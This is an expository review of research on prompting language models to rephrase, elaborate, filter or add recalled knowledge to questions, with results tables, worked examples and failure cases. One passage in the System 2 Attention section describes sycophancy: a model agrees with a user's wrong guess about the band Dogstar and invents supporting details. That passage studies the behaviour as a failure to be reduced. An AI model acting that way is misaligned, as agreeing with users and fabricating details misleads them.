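The table gives GPT-4's accuracy with the one-prompt form on ten tasks, each with 104 to 369 questions. GPT-4 had supplied the famous people and birth dates used in the birthday questions, so those questions tested whether it could use facts it already had.

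| Task | Question alone | Rephrase and Respond |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born on an even day? | 54.3% | 93.3% |
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58.1% | 84.0% |
| Was this person born in an even year? | 57.1% | 89.5% |
| Which of two people was born first? | 98.4% | 100% |
| Commonsense questions | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| Working out a date | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 79.6% | 84.5% |
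| Joining the last letters of two names | 52.1% | 99.1% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 21.4% | 86.8% |
| Following a coin through two flips | 74.6% | 99.1% |

The average rose from 64.95% to 89.77%. Four other wordings of the instruction averaged between 87.2% and 89.0%, so the exact phrasing mattered little.

Ambiguity can explain the gains on questions about even days, months and years, but more than half of the total gain came from the letter and coin tasks. An instruction to take the last letters of two names and join them is hardly ambiguous, and Deng and colleagues had already added a note to the coin puzzles explaining that "flip" means "reverse". The average gain on the four tasks about ages, commonsense, dates and sport was only 3.5 points.

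### Rewording or working?

The outputs that Deng and colleagues print suggest that written reasoning could explain the letter and coin results. Asked directly to join the last letters of "Beth Joel", GPT-4 wrote only "hel". With Rephrase and Respond, it restated the task, noted that the last letters were "h" and "l", and then wrote "hl". Its direct answers to the coin puzzles were only "Yes" or "No". The direct prompt allowed GPT-4 to write out steps first, but in these examples it didn't, whereas the instruction to rephrase usually led it to do so. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of new wording from the effect of written reasoning.

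The two-step form only partly separates these effects. On the coin puzzles, GPT-4's second output was again just "Yes" or "No", and all the printed examples were correct. But one rephrased question included the result of the first flip, heads to tails, so some of the reasoning was already in the question.

A comparison with chain of thought would help, because both conditions would then include written reasoning. The ten-task results don't include one. Deng and colleagues did compare the two methods on two other tasks, but they chose those tasks as examples of chain of thought failing to help.

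In one test, GPT-4 had to supply the missing first character of a four-character Chinese idiom. It scored 32.38% when asked directly, 31.43% with chain of thought and 35.24% with Rephrase and Respond. The researchers take the chain-of-thought score as evidence that the method can do harm on hard tasks by adding invented steps. But the test had only 105 idioms, so the scores correspond to 34, 33 and 37 correct answers. The standard error of each score is about 4.6 points, which is larger than any of the differences between them.

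The result on the other task, StereoSet, is stronger. Each of its 220 items gives a short context and three sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. GPT-4 avoided the irrelevant sentence 84.1% of the time both when answering directly and with chain of thought, but 97.7% of the time with rephrasing, a difference of 30 items. Deng and colleagues count declining to choose either of the other two sentences as the fair response, and GPT-4 did this 6.8% of the time when answering directly, 35.0% with chain of thought and 42.3% with rephrasing. Because StereoSet tests for bias, and the best response may be not to choose at all, these results are poor evidence about problems that need several steps of calculation or logic.

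Deng and colleagues also tested rephrasing on faulty worked examples of the last-letter task. The written steps joined the first letters of a name ("EM" for Elon Musk), but the stated answer was the correct "nk". After four such examples, GPT-4 got only 52.3% of the four-name problems right, mostly because it imitated the faulty steps. When it rephrased the examples first, it corrected them, and its accuracy rose to 95.5%.

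### When the model already reasons in steps

Two other methods have been tested by having the model reason in steps both with and without rewriting the question. *EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) changed the usual instruction to think step by step so that the model also repeated or rephrased the question. In the paper's example, Kelly has 5 quarters and 2 dimes and spends 55 cents on a can of pop. With ordinary chain of thought, the model added up her coins and answered 145 cents, without subtracting the purchase. When it restated the question first, it subtracted the 55 cents and answered 90.

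The experiments mainly used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code. In the few-shot condition, each example in the prompt rewrote the question as one compound sentence before giving a worked solution. Compared with ordinary few-shot chain of thought, this raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.4 points on six tests of arithmetic and reading. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.9%. Repeating the question word for word also helped. Multiple-choice tests showed no consistent gain, and asking for two or three rephrasings worked less well than asking for one.

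The zero-shot results depended heavily on wording. Telling the model to "repeat" the question and think step by step lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 49.3% to 44.6%, but telling it to "reiterate" the question raised it to 51.1%. These words mean almost the same thing, so a gain or loss of a few points with one prompt is weak evidence about rephrasing in general.

Liao and colleagues' method, Problem Elaboration Prompting, has the model split a problem into segments and explain each one. The same prompt then tells the model to solve the problem step by step. In the problem about Bobby's and Brian's video games, the elaboration put Brian's loss of 5 games in its own segment, so the model could subtract those games before making the comparison.

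The table shows zero-shot chain-of-thought results with and without elaboration. The last column is the average change across GSM8K and three other sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K without elaboration | GSM8K with elaboration | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% | 27.3% | +0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.5% | 42.0% | +0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.5% | 41.7% | −1.0 |
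| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.6% | 70.7% | +0.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 50.2% | 60.1% | +4.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 82.0% | +0.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.93 points on GSM8K comes from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was already old when the paper appeared. For the other five models, the average change ranged from −1.0 to +0.7 points. When the two OpenAI models reasoned in words, elaboration added an average of 4.7 points for text-davinci-003 and 0.6 for gpt-3.5-turbo. When they instead wrote a program to compute the answer, it added an average of 1.3 points for each. With majority voting over 20 samples, it added 3.1 points for text-davinci-003 and 0.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

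Small gains like these are hard to separate from the effect of the chosen prompt. Liao and colleagues chose theirs using 200 simple arithmetic problems from the training set. On these, the model scored 80% and 84% with two ordinary chain-of-thought instructions, and between 80% and 87% with four short elaboration instructions. It scored only 62% with a fifth, much longer one that asked for a more thorough elaboration, with self-contained phrases of one idea each, then detailed explanations, definitions of terms, implied messages and precise professional vocabulary.

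They also tested splitting and explaining separately, using gpt-3.5-turbo. On the 1,000 problems of SVAMP, another arithmetic set, chain of thought scored 78.6%. Splitting alone scored 83.6%, explaining alone 83.1% and the full method 83.2%, so either part alone did about as well as the full method. On GSM8K, splitting alone was slightly better than the full method (82.8% against 82.0%) and about level with plain chain of thought. The parts differed more on problems with distractors, where splitting alone scored 79.0%, explaining alone 82.2% and both together 83.0%. Splitting leaves the irrelevant piece in place, but explaining each piece may make it clearer that one of them doesn't affect the answer.

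### Distractors and opinions

Rewriting looks more useful when the prompt contains distracting information. GSM-IC is a version of GSM8K with an irrelevant sentence added to each problem. On 1,000 of its problems, Liao and colleagues found that elaboration raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%. Without elaboration, telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised it to 83.2%. Using both raised it to 87.7%. But when the prompt also included a worked example, the instruction alone gave 88.4%, and adding elaboration lowered this to 87.1%. A user who suspects that a prompt contains irrelevant information could therefore get most of the benefit by adding that instruction.

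A more drastic approach is to have the model delete the distractor. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had the model rewrite the prompt with only the relevant parts, then answer from the rewrite alone. "System 2" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking, and "attention" is the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its context. The method doesn't change that mechanism. It consists of prompting a model to rewrite its context (*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, 2026).

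In one GSM-IC problem, Mary has 3 times as much candy as Megan and then adds 10 pieces. Megan has 5 pieces, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, included the 1,000 books in an equation and answered that Mary has 328 pieces. After rewriting the problem without Max, it correctly answered 25.

With on-topic distractors, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 61.3%, and with unrelated distractors it rose by about 12 points. The model reasoned in steps in every condition, so written reasoning in the answer cannot explain the difference. Unlike Liao and colleagues, Weston and Sukhbaatar found no consistent benefit from telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences. They used a different model, which may have been worse at following that instruction while solving the problem.

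They also tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They added a remark to each factual question, suggesting a right or wrong answer or casting doubt on the right one. When a user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and guessed Johnny Depp, the model agreed and made up details of Depp's career with the band. After rewriting the question without the guess, the model correctly named Keanu Reeves. The table shows its accuracy on 200 prompts, as graded by GPT-4.

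| What the model answered from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Original and rewritten question together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten question alone | 80.3% |
| Question to which nobody had added an opinion | 82.0% |

The rewrite recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the opinions. A plain instruction recovered about half, but it worked badly when the user suggested a wrong answer. In those cases the model was right only 38% of the time, compared with 82% when it saw no opinion. Adding "Let's think step by step" made accuracy worse. Rewriting is a disadvantage when the user is right, because it deletes helpful suggestions along with misleading ones. When users suggested the correct answer, the model did better with their opinion than without it.

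In a third test, the model commented on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike, have written or not have written. GPT-4 rated the comments for quality out of 5 and for objectivity on a scale where neutral comments scored 5. Quality hardly changed, while objectivity rose from 2.23 to 3.82, higher than the 3.0 the model scored on prompts without an opinion. This is less clearly an improvement than the gain on factual questions, because a model that plainly criticizes a bad argument gets a lower objectivity score.

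A model may not need to write out a new version of the question each time. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) describes models that were trained to answer directly and kept the benefits of System 2 Attention or Rephrase and Respond while using a fraction of the computation. The trained models sometimes did better than the original method, but the approach did not work for every task.

### Keeping or replacing the original question

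In the test with opinions, the model did worse when it could still see the original question. Mekala and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary problems. On GSM8K with few-shot chain of thought, their model scored 61.1% with the original question alone, 62.1% with the compound-sentence version alone, and 65.9% with both.

The difference was larger for a rewrite that put the final question first. On GSM8K, it scored 55.1% alone and 64.4% with the original. On reading questions with long passages about census data, the same kind of rewrite scored 48.1% alone and 75.3% with the original. Mekala and colleagues found that some of their rephrasings had lost information from the passages. The model could still get that information from the original when both versions were in its context.

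These findings are compatible. An ordinary problem contains only what the model needs, so deleting the original can only lose information. But in the opinion test, the original also contained the remark that caused the errors. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that their method loses information whenever the model wrongly judges something irrelevant. They also noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying mistakes, such as cutting off the end of a long poem.

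However, restating a question can help even when the distractor remains. Mekala and colleagues tried restating on GSM-IC, where the model copied the irrelevant sentence along with everything else. Zero-shot chain of thought still improved from 46.7% to 52.8%. They could not explain why restating a question improves performance.

### When the rewrite changes the problem

Liao and colleagues publish several problems in which elaboration led gpt-3.5-turbo to a wrong answer. In one, a design firm charges $129 to hang 4 mirrors, 2 shelves, 1 chandelier and 10 pictures, plus $15 for each additional item. Angela has 6 mirrors, 2 chandeliers and 20 pictures. This is 2 mirrors, 1 chandelier and 10 pictures more than the fee covers, so she pays $129 + 13 × $15 = $324. In its elaboration, the model added a question about how many "additional items" Angela needed and counted all 28 of her items, which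 led to an answer of $549. The original problem leaves the reader to work out which items are additional. The model answered that question wrongly in its elaboration, which put a false statement into its own context.

In another problem, Mrs. Harrington buys 12 boxes of 20 oranges and gives her mother and sister 2 boxes each. She then keeps a quarter of the oranges and sells the rest. She has 160 oranges after the gifts, so she keeps 40 and sells 120. The model's elaboration listed the quarter as a separate fact, without the word "then", and the model took a quarter of all 240 oranges and answered 100. The elaboration also shortened the gift to "2 boxes", but the model correctly counted 2 for each woman. The original wording was still in the context, which may be how the model recovered that detail, but it still missed that the quarter applied only to the oranges left after the gifts.

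Splitting a problem into segments can also separate facts that belong together. One problem asks how far Bernice has left after driving 325 kilometres "for 4 days" of a 1,955-kilometre journey. With ordinary chain of thought, the model multiplied 325 by 4 and correctly answered 655. The elaboration put the distance and the number of days in separate segments, and the model then subtracted 325 only once and answered 1,630.

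A model can elaborate a problem accurately and still answer it incorrectly. In one example, a plumber charges $35 "per hour, or part thereof", so a job of 2.25 hours costs as much as one of 3 hours. The elaboration copied this phrase correctly, but the solution charged for exactly 2.25 hours. Chain of thought without elaboration had rounded up. Liao and colleagues suggest that elaboration may focus the model on what the problem states and make it less likely to connect a phrase like "part thereof" with the need to round up. They selected this case as an example, so it illustrates how elaboration can fail but doesn't indicate how often.

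Weaker models make more mistakes when they rewrite questions. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained more from the two-step method than GPT-3.5 or Vicuna-13B, and that both weaker models did slightly worse on the sport questions with the method than without it. GPT-3.5 sometimes ended its rewrite with a request to rephrase the question, and then responded with another rephrased question instead of an answer. This happened on 45 of the 220 sport questions and 21 of the 369 date questions. Deng and colleagues deleted these requests before scoring, so an ordinary user would have seen worse results.

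Deng and colleagues also gave Vicuna questions that GPT-4 had rephrased. Its accuracy was higher than with its own rephrasings, rising from 58.1% to 61.9% on even days, from 32.8% to 37.7% on dates and from 5.5% to 10.5% on joining the last letters of two names. They take this as evidence that a stronger model can clarify questions for a weaker one. The gains are small, though, and the scores remained low. Guessing gives 50% on even days, so Vicuna did only somewhat better than chance when the question was clear. It seems to have struggled mainly with carrying out the task, which better wording could do little to fix.

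### Tests on newer models

Two groups compared their own ways of improving prompts with several other methods, including rephrasing. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested rephrasing on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and *ORPP* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The table gives average scores, which for Qwen are plain averages of the results on its six tests.

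| Model | Number of tests | Asked directly | Chain of thought | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 61.6 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 66.7 |

Rephrasing changed the average by between −0.5 and +0.7 points compared with asking directly, far less than the original 25-point gain. It did worse than chain of thought for all three models.

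Duan and colleagues prompted Qwen to make the question easier to understand, minimise ambiguity and consider edge cases, and then to solve it step by step. This was in effect a chain-of-thought prompt with rephrasing added, which makes the comparison with chain of thought informative. On these averages, the added rephrasing lowered Qwen's score by about 1 point.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, rephrasing raised accuracy from 72.4% to 79.1% on the Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. On LIAR, a set of political claims to check, it lowered the score from 63.5 to 50.5. Without LIAR, rephrasing would have averaged 63.7, slightly above the 63.4 for chain of thought. The score may have dropped because the truth of a political claim often depends on its exact words, which rephrasing may change.

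The results for Qwen varied less but followed no simple pattern. On GPQA, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, rephrasing lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points (6 answers) and raised the larger one's by 4.5 points (9 answers). On two sets of hard mathematics problems, rephrasing lowered the larger model's scores by 2.9 and 2.5 points. Both models improved by 1.7 to 2.5 points on a medical exam and on one broad test of science and mathematics.

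These are not exact replications. Both groups were testing their own methods and had little reason to look for the best rephrasing prompt. Duan and colleagues took their wording from Xiang and colleagues, not from the original paper. But newer models also answer differently when asked directly. In a chemistry problem that Duan and colleagues print, Qwen worked through each reaction in turn without being asked, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 had answered "hel". If much of the original gain came from getting the model to write out its working, the gain should shrink once models do this anyway. Neither group repeated the birthday, letter or coin questions, so rephrasing might still help newer models with a phrase like "even month".

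## Can a model supply knowledge the question leaves out?

A model can supply missing knowledge if it learned that knowledge in training, but it can also write false statements and then base its answer on them. In experiments from 2020 to 2023, language models often did better after writing down relevant facts, principles or worked examples. Some of these gains depended on generating many texts per question and choosing among them.

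These methods target mistakes in which a model fails to use knowledge that appears in its other outputs. In an example from *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy*, GPT-3 called a mixture of grape juice and cranberry juice a deadly poison, although its other outputs treated both juices as safe. The question was already clear, so rephrasing it would probably not have helped. The model needed its context to include the facts about each juice.

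### Self-talk

Shwartz, West and colleagues introduced self-talk, a four-step method for answering multiple-choice questions, in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (April 2020).

1. A person writes question openings that suit the task, such as "What is the purpose of".
2. The model completes each opening in five ways, adding at most six tokens.
3. The model writes ten short answers to each question, starting from a matching opening such as "The purpose of the internship is". These answers are the "clarifications", and a program discards the questions.
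4. The program inserts each answer option into the problem, adds one clarification at a time and has a model score the resulting text.

The score of a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ is its average loss, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Each option keeps the lowest loss it reaches with any clarification, and the option with the lowest loss wins.

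One problem is to decide which of two graduates, Brett or Ian, found a job less quickly, given that only one of them had an internship. The model generates a question about the purpose of the internship and answers that it is to help people find jobs. This fact, which the problem leaves out, suggests that the graduate without an internship took longer.

The table gives accuracy for the best setups with and without self-talk. The last column gives the change averaged over all the scoring models, as a range across the models that wrote the clarifications. This comparison is fairer because the best setups with and without self-talk sometimes used different scoring models.

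| Benchmark | Subject | Without self-talk | With self-talk | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and effects | 53.0% | 66.0% | +4.4 to +7.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 63.4% | 69.5% | +3.6 to +4.1 |
| MC-TACO | Timing of events | 50.6% | 58.0% | +1.8 to +3.2 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 41.1% | 43.9% | +1.7 to +2.2 |
| WinoGrande | Which person or thing a sentence refers to | 54.8% | 55.1% | −0.3 to +0.1 |
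| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 34.0% | 26.9% | −4.0 to −3.1 |

The models were GPT-2 and others of its generation. Only the best COPA and MC-TACO setups used the same model to write the clarifications and score the answers, so the other clarifications did not strictly come from the model that used them.

Shwartz and colleagues also had crowd workers judge clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers rated about 60% of the clarifications factually correct but only about 40% helpful, though these figures include some clarifications from outside knowledge sources. An unhelpful clarification may still raise an option's score by adding words related to that option, much as repeated mentions of an answer biased GPT-2 toward it on the ChainRuler puzzles. A gain from self-talk is therefore weak evidence that the model used the knowledge in the clarification.

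Larger models wrote better clarifications. In *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy*, a small version of GPT-2 produced a full set of usable clarifications for about 235 of 1,267 WinoGrande problems, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, did so for about 1,230.

### When generated text made answers worse

A month after self-talk appeared, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* that generated text lowered accuracy. They tested BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "Allan Sandage works in the field of ____." Betz and colleagues cited this experiment in their GPT-2 study.

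| Text added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Passage about a different subject | 30.0% |
| Text from a language model | 29.0% |
| Paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia | 42.8% |
| Wikipedia passage chosen to match the fact | 63.6% |

Sandage was an astronomer, but BERT's top answer for his field was "engineering" when it was given no added text. The generated text contained questions about how many hours a week he worked and whether he got paid, and with it BERT answered "finance". When given a retrieved paragraph about variable stars instead, BERT answered "astronomy".

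BERT was trained in part to classify whether one passage plausibly follows another. It classified only 10% to 14% of the passages about different subjects as plausible continuations, and these passages did little harm. It classified at least 95% of the generated texts as plausible continuations. Petroni and colleagues suggest that this made BERT less able to ignore a generated text that was wrong or irrelevant.

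On the largest group of questions, the generated texts changed 7.0% of BERT's answers from wrong to right and 8.2% from right to wrong. Texts that contained the right answer helped more often than they hurt (4.6% against 2.0%), while texts without it hurt more often than they helped (6.2% against 2.5%).

Several differences could explain why self-talk did better. It produced many clarifications and used the one that best supported an answer, whereas BERT received a single five-sentence text regardless of its quality. Self-talk's question openings steered the model towards useful topics such as purposes and definitions, while the other generator continued from the question without such guidance. BERT also had to name specific facts, such as a birthplace, whereas self-talk only involved choosing between given answers to commonsense questions.

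The text for BERT also came from a separate model trained on news, so the experiment did not test knowledge drawn from BERT itself. Neither study varied these features one at a time. Selection alone does not guarantee a gain, though, since self-talk also selected its clarifications on CommonsenseQA, and accuracy fell there.

### Writing down facts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the fixed question openings with examples. Their prompt showed GPT-3 five questions, each with a helpful statement that did not give away the answer. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the statement was that birds have two wings and a penguin is a kind of bird. GPT-3 then wrote 20 statements about each new question. A second model answered the question once with each statement and once without any, and the program chose the answer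 with the highest probability in any run.

One item claimed that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. The answering model labeled this claim true with near certainty, but labeled it false with near certainty when the claim came after the generated statement "The player with the lowest score wins".

On NumerSense, which asks for missing number words, the method raised the accuracy of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, from 64.1% to 72.5%. On CommonsenseQA, where self-talk had failed, it raised T5's accuracy from 39.9% to 47.3%. Self-talk's openings raised it to 45.4% when GPT-3 wrote the clarifications, so self-talk may have failed earlier because it used weaker models.

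In most of these tests, one model wrote the statements and another answered the questions. When GPT-3 did both on NumerSense, its accuracy rose by 9.0 points, which is better evidence that a model can benefit from its own knowledge. Statements from versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer did not significantly improve T5's accuracy.

Two experts labelled a sample of the selected statements that had changed whether T5's answer was right. They judged 83% of the sample to be factually correct, but of the statements that misled T5 and that they considered harmful, 86% were false.

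### Reciting a passage

A passage can supply more context than a single statement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models recite passages from memory because questions often look unlike the text that models learn from. A textbook is unlikely to state that the tenth decimal of π is 5, but it may well print 3.1415926535, and a model that reproduces this can read off the digit. The prompt contained a few questions with relevant passages, and the model then wrote a passage for the new question and answered from it. They repeated this 20 times per question and took the most common answer.

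On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, OpenAI's Codex scored 31.5% when it answered directly, 33.2% when given a passage from a standard search program, 35.8% when it first recited a passage from memory, and 49.3% when given a passage known to contain the answer. UL2, a weaker Google model, did better with the search program's passages than with its own.

Much of the gain from recitation may have come from voting. On 1,024 trivia questions, UL2 scored 48.7% when it answered directly and 53.4% with a vote over the answers from 20 recited passages. Answers from individual recitations were right only 45.7% of the time, less often than direct answers, though the program drew the passages partly at random, which may have lowered this figure. The direct answers had no vote, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of recitation from that of voting.

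A test with questions that combine facts from several documents is more informative, because chain of thought and recitation each used 20 samples. Google's PaLM scored 23.7% with chain of thought and 26.5% with recitation.

Recitation usually failed because the passage lacked the answer. On the trivia questions, about 41% of UL2's passages contained the answer. UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when the passage contained the answer and 21% of the time when it did not. Part of this gap probably exists because UL2 is more likely both to recite a useful passage and to answer correctly when the question is easy. For 21% of the questions, none of the 20 passages contained the right answer, so voting could do little to help.

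### Recalling a principle or a similar problem

A model can also recall how to solve a problem. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced step-back prompting, in which the model first states the general principle behind a question and then applies it. In one example, the question is what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The principle is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. With the amount of gas fixed, pressure is proportional to temperature divided by volume, so it falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value.

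On high-school physics questions, PaLM 2-L scored 66.4% when prompted directly, 65.0% with chain of thought and 73.2% with step-back prompting. GPT-4 improved less, from 82.9% with chain of thought to 84.5% with step-back prompting. On GSM8K, step-back prompting was no better than chain of thought for PaLM 2-L, probably because school arithmetic has few principles worth recalling.

The method corrected 20.5% of PaLM 2-L's physics answers and introduced errors in 11.9% (both apparently shares of all the questions). More than 90% of the remaining errors occurred after the model had stated the right principle, mostly in its reasoning or mathematics.

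The paper's largest gain, 27 points, came on questions about what was true at a particular time. In that test the model turned a narrow question, such as which school someone attended in autumn 1954, into a broader one about the person's education. A search program then used the broader question to retrieve documents, so the gain is not evidence about the model's recall.

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a single prompt that tells the model to recall three relevant but distinct problems, describe and solve them, and then solve the original. They call this analogical prompting. One problem was to find the probability that both pilots get fish when six crew members receive three steak and three fish meals at random. GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles without replacement. It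 then used the same method on the meals and got 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 33.9% with zero-shot chain of thought, 34.9% with five fixed worked examples and 37.3% with examples it wrote itself. Weaker models gained little or nothing from writing their own examples. On GSM8K, text-curie-001 scored 2% with or without self-written examples. text-davinci-001 rose from 6% to 9% with them, but scored 11% when the prompt contained similar problems from the training set. The much stronger text-davinci-003 scored higher with its own examples (61%) than with those from the training set (57%).

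Yasunaga and colleagues checked the recalled examples for 50 problems the model had solved and 50 it had failed.

| Recalled examples | Solved problems | Failed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 6 | 10 |
| Relevant, with wrong solutions | 9 | 12 |
| Relevant and correct | 35 | 28 |

Bad examples were only somewhat more common among the failures, and the model solved some problems despite them. When good examples did not lead to a right answer, the most common reason was that the new problem differed from them, for instance by being harder. In other cases the model followed an example too closely.

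### How a false fact reaches the answer

Once a model has written a false statement, that statement is part of *e* in p(a|c,e), and the model computes the answer from it just as it would from a true one. Nothing in the text marks the statement as doubtful. It is also likely to be on topic, and BERT's results suggest that on-topic text is harder to discount than off-topic text.

Choosing among many generated statements only partly protects against false ones. Self-talk and generated knowledge prompting select the statement that most strongly supports some answer, and a confidently worded false statement can support an answer as strongly as a true one. Majority voting removes errors that vary between samples, but not an error that the model repeats in most of them.

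However, models do not always follow their context. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted facts from their training. Models tended to favour the memorised answer more when they were larger or the subject was better known, although model families differed considerably. The researchers supplied the contradicting statements, but if models treat their own statements the same way, a false one would do the most harm on obscure subjects, where their recall is also least reliable.

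### Writing a passage to search with

False details matter less when a model writes a passage only to help a search engine. Web queries are often two or three words long and may share few words with the documents that answer them. In query expansion, a model writes a passage that might answer the query, and the search engine looks for documents that resemble it. HyDE prompts for the passage without examples, while query2doc includes examples of queries with matching documents. An invented date in the passage does little harm if the search still finds the right documents, because the answer can come from them.

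*Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (Macmillan-Scott, Goworek and Özyiğit, 2025) compares several prompts for searching across languages. One was Rephrase and Respond, adapted to use the rephrased query as the expansion. The table shows how often a relevant document appeared in the top ten results when Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, wrote the expansions. The title queries were names of Wikipedia articles, and the questions were translated Bing searches.

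| Prompt | Title queries | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 69.4% | 38.6% |
| Write a passage | 85.1% | 40.6% |
| Chain of thought | 82.7% | 41.7% |
| Rephrase and Respond | 79.6% | 41.7% |
| Passage, with examples | 79.6% | 41.7% |

Expansion helped short queries much more than longer ones, and the simplest prompt worked best for them. With chain of thought and rephrasing, models often added filler such as "To answer this query, I will provide information about". The filler hurt search results because the search program matched words. When the prompt contained examples, models sometimes included material from them.

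Keeping the original query was important for the longer questions. Aya Expanse 8B, another open model, translated each question and then wrote a passage. Searching with the passage alone found the right document 37.1% of the time, less often than searching with the unexpanded query. Searching with the original query and the passage together raised this to 40.9%.

An expansion can also use the wrong meaning of a word. The paper illustrates its method with the French query "nom d'origine du mercure", where "du mercure" normally refers to the metal. The English translation, "original name of mercury", does not make this clear, and the model wrote a passage about the Roman god and the planet.

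### Newer models

Recalled facts still help at least one more recent model. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. When it reasoned about factual questions, it tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe how it would search. When the researchers put the recalled facts in the prompt, the model answered better even with reasoning off, and better still with reasoning on. They call this effect "factual priming".

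This test is closer to self-elicited knowledge than most of the earlier ones, because the facts came from the same model. But they came from its trained reasoning, so the result does not show that prompts like those in self-talk would help a model that already reasons. The researchers also thought deleting every mention of the answer from the recalled text would be too drastic, since a model may mention the answer while still recalling facts. Some of the benefit may therefore come from lists that already included the answer.

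Researchers still prompt models to recall facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares direct answering with an instruction to think step by step, recall the relevant facts carefully and avoid "jumping to a premature answer".

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored but fail to produce when asked directly. In its example, a model asked where the band Oasis played their first show gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts. Writing about the band's early days in Manchester could help it recall the right venue, the Boardwalk. A model that had never stored this fact might still infer it from the band's origins in Manchester and the club's reputation for hosting new groups. That inference is much less reliable than recall, because the same reasoning would point to the Boardwalk for Manchester bands that first played elsewhere.

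## Why can text that adds no new information improve the answer?

A model's elaboration adds no evidence about the answer beyond what the problem and the model's parameters already contain. If the elaboration still improves the answer, the model must not have used all of that information when it answered directly. Experiments support four explanations: the model processes the question a second time, it does more computation before answering, it can build on intermediate results, or certain words lead it to write a more careful kind of text. Most studies of elaboration change several of these factors at once.

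### The puzzle

As before, *c* is the problem, *e* the elaboration and *a* the model's answer. Let *θ* be the model's parameters and *y* the true answer. A program produces *e* from *c* and *θ*, perhaps with the help of random numbers, and never looks up *y*. Once *c* and *θ* are fixed, the chance of getting a particular elaboration is therefore the same whatever the true answer is:

P(e|c,θ,y) = P(e|c,θ)

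Bayes' rule says how much reading *e* should change the probability of *y*:

P(y|c,θ,e) = P(y|c,θ) × P(e|c,θ,y) / P(e|c,θ)

The last two terms cancel, which leaves P(y|c,θ,e) = P(y|c,θ). An ideal reasoner, who could work out everything that follows from *c* and *θ*, would therefore do equally well with or without the elaboration. Even if the parameters hold a lot of information about the answer, the ideal reasoner already has that information before reading the elaboration.

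The probability p(a|c) comes from a single run through the network, called a forward pass, which doesn't extract everything that follows from *c* and *θ*. Any gain from a self-elicited elaboration must come from this limit. Similarly, a note that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 greatly helps someone working out 17 × 24 if they can do only one easy step at a time, but not if they see at once that the answer is 408.

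The argument does not cover text from a search engine or a stronger model, which can add information.

Added text can help with limits specific to certain problems. GPT-2 counted mentions of an answer, so extra mentions could help it. A rewrite can settle an ambiguity or remove a distractor, and writing about a subject can help a model recall a fact. The four explanations below could also apply to a clear question with no distractors or missing facts.

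### A second reading

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, a list of numbers represents each token, and attention updates this list with information from other tokens. In most language models, attention only reaches backwards, so the representation of an early token can't reflect anything that comes later. If a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th, the model has processed all the names before the question appears.

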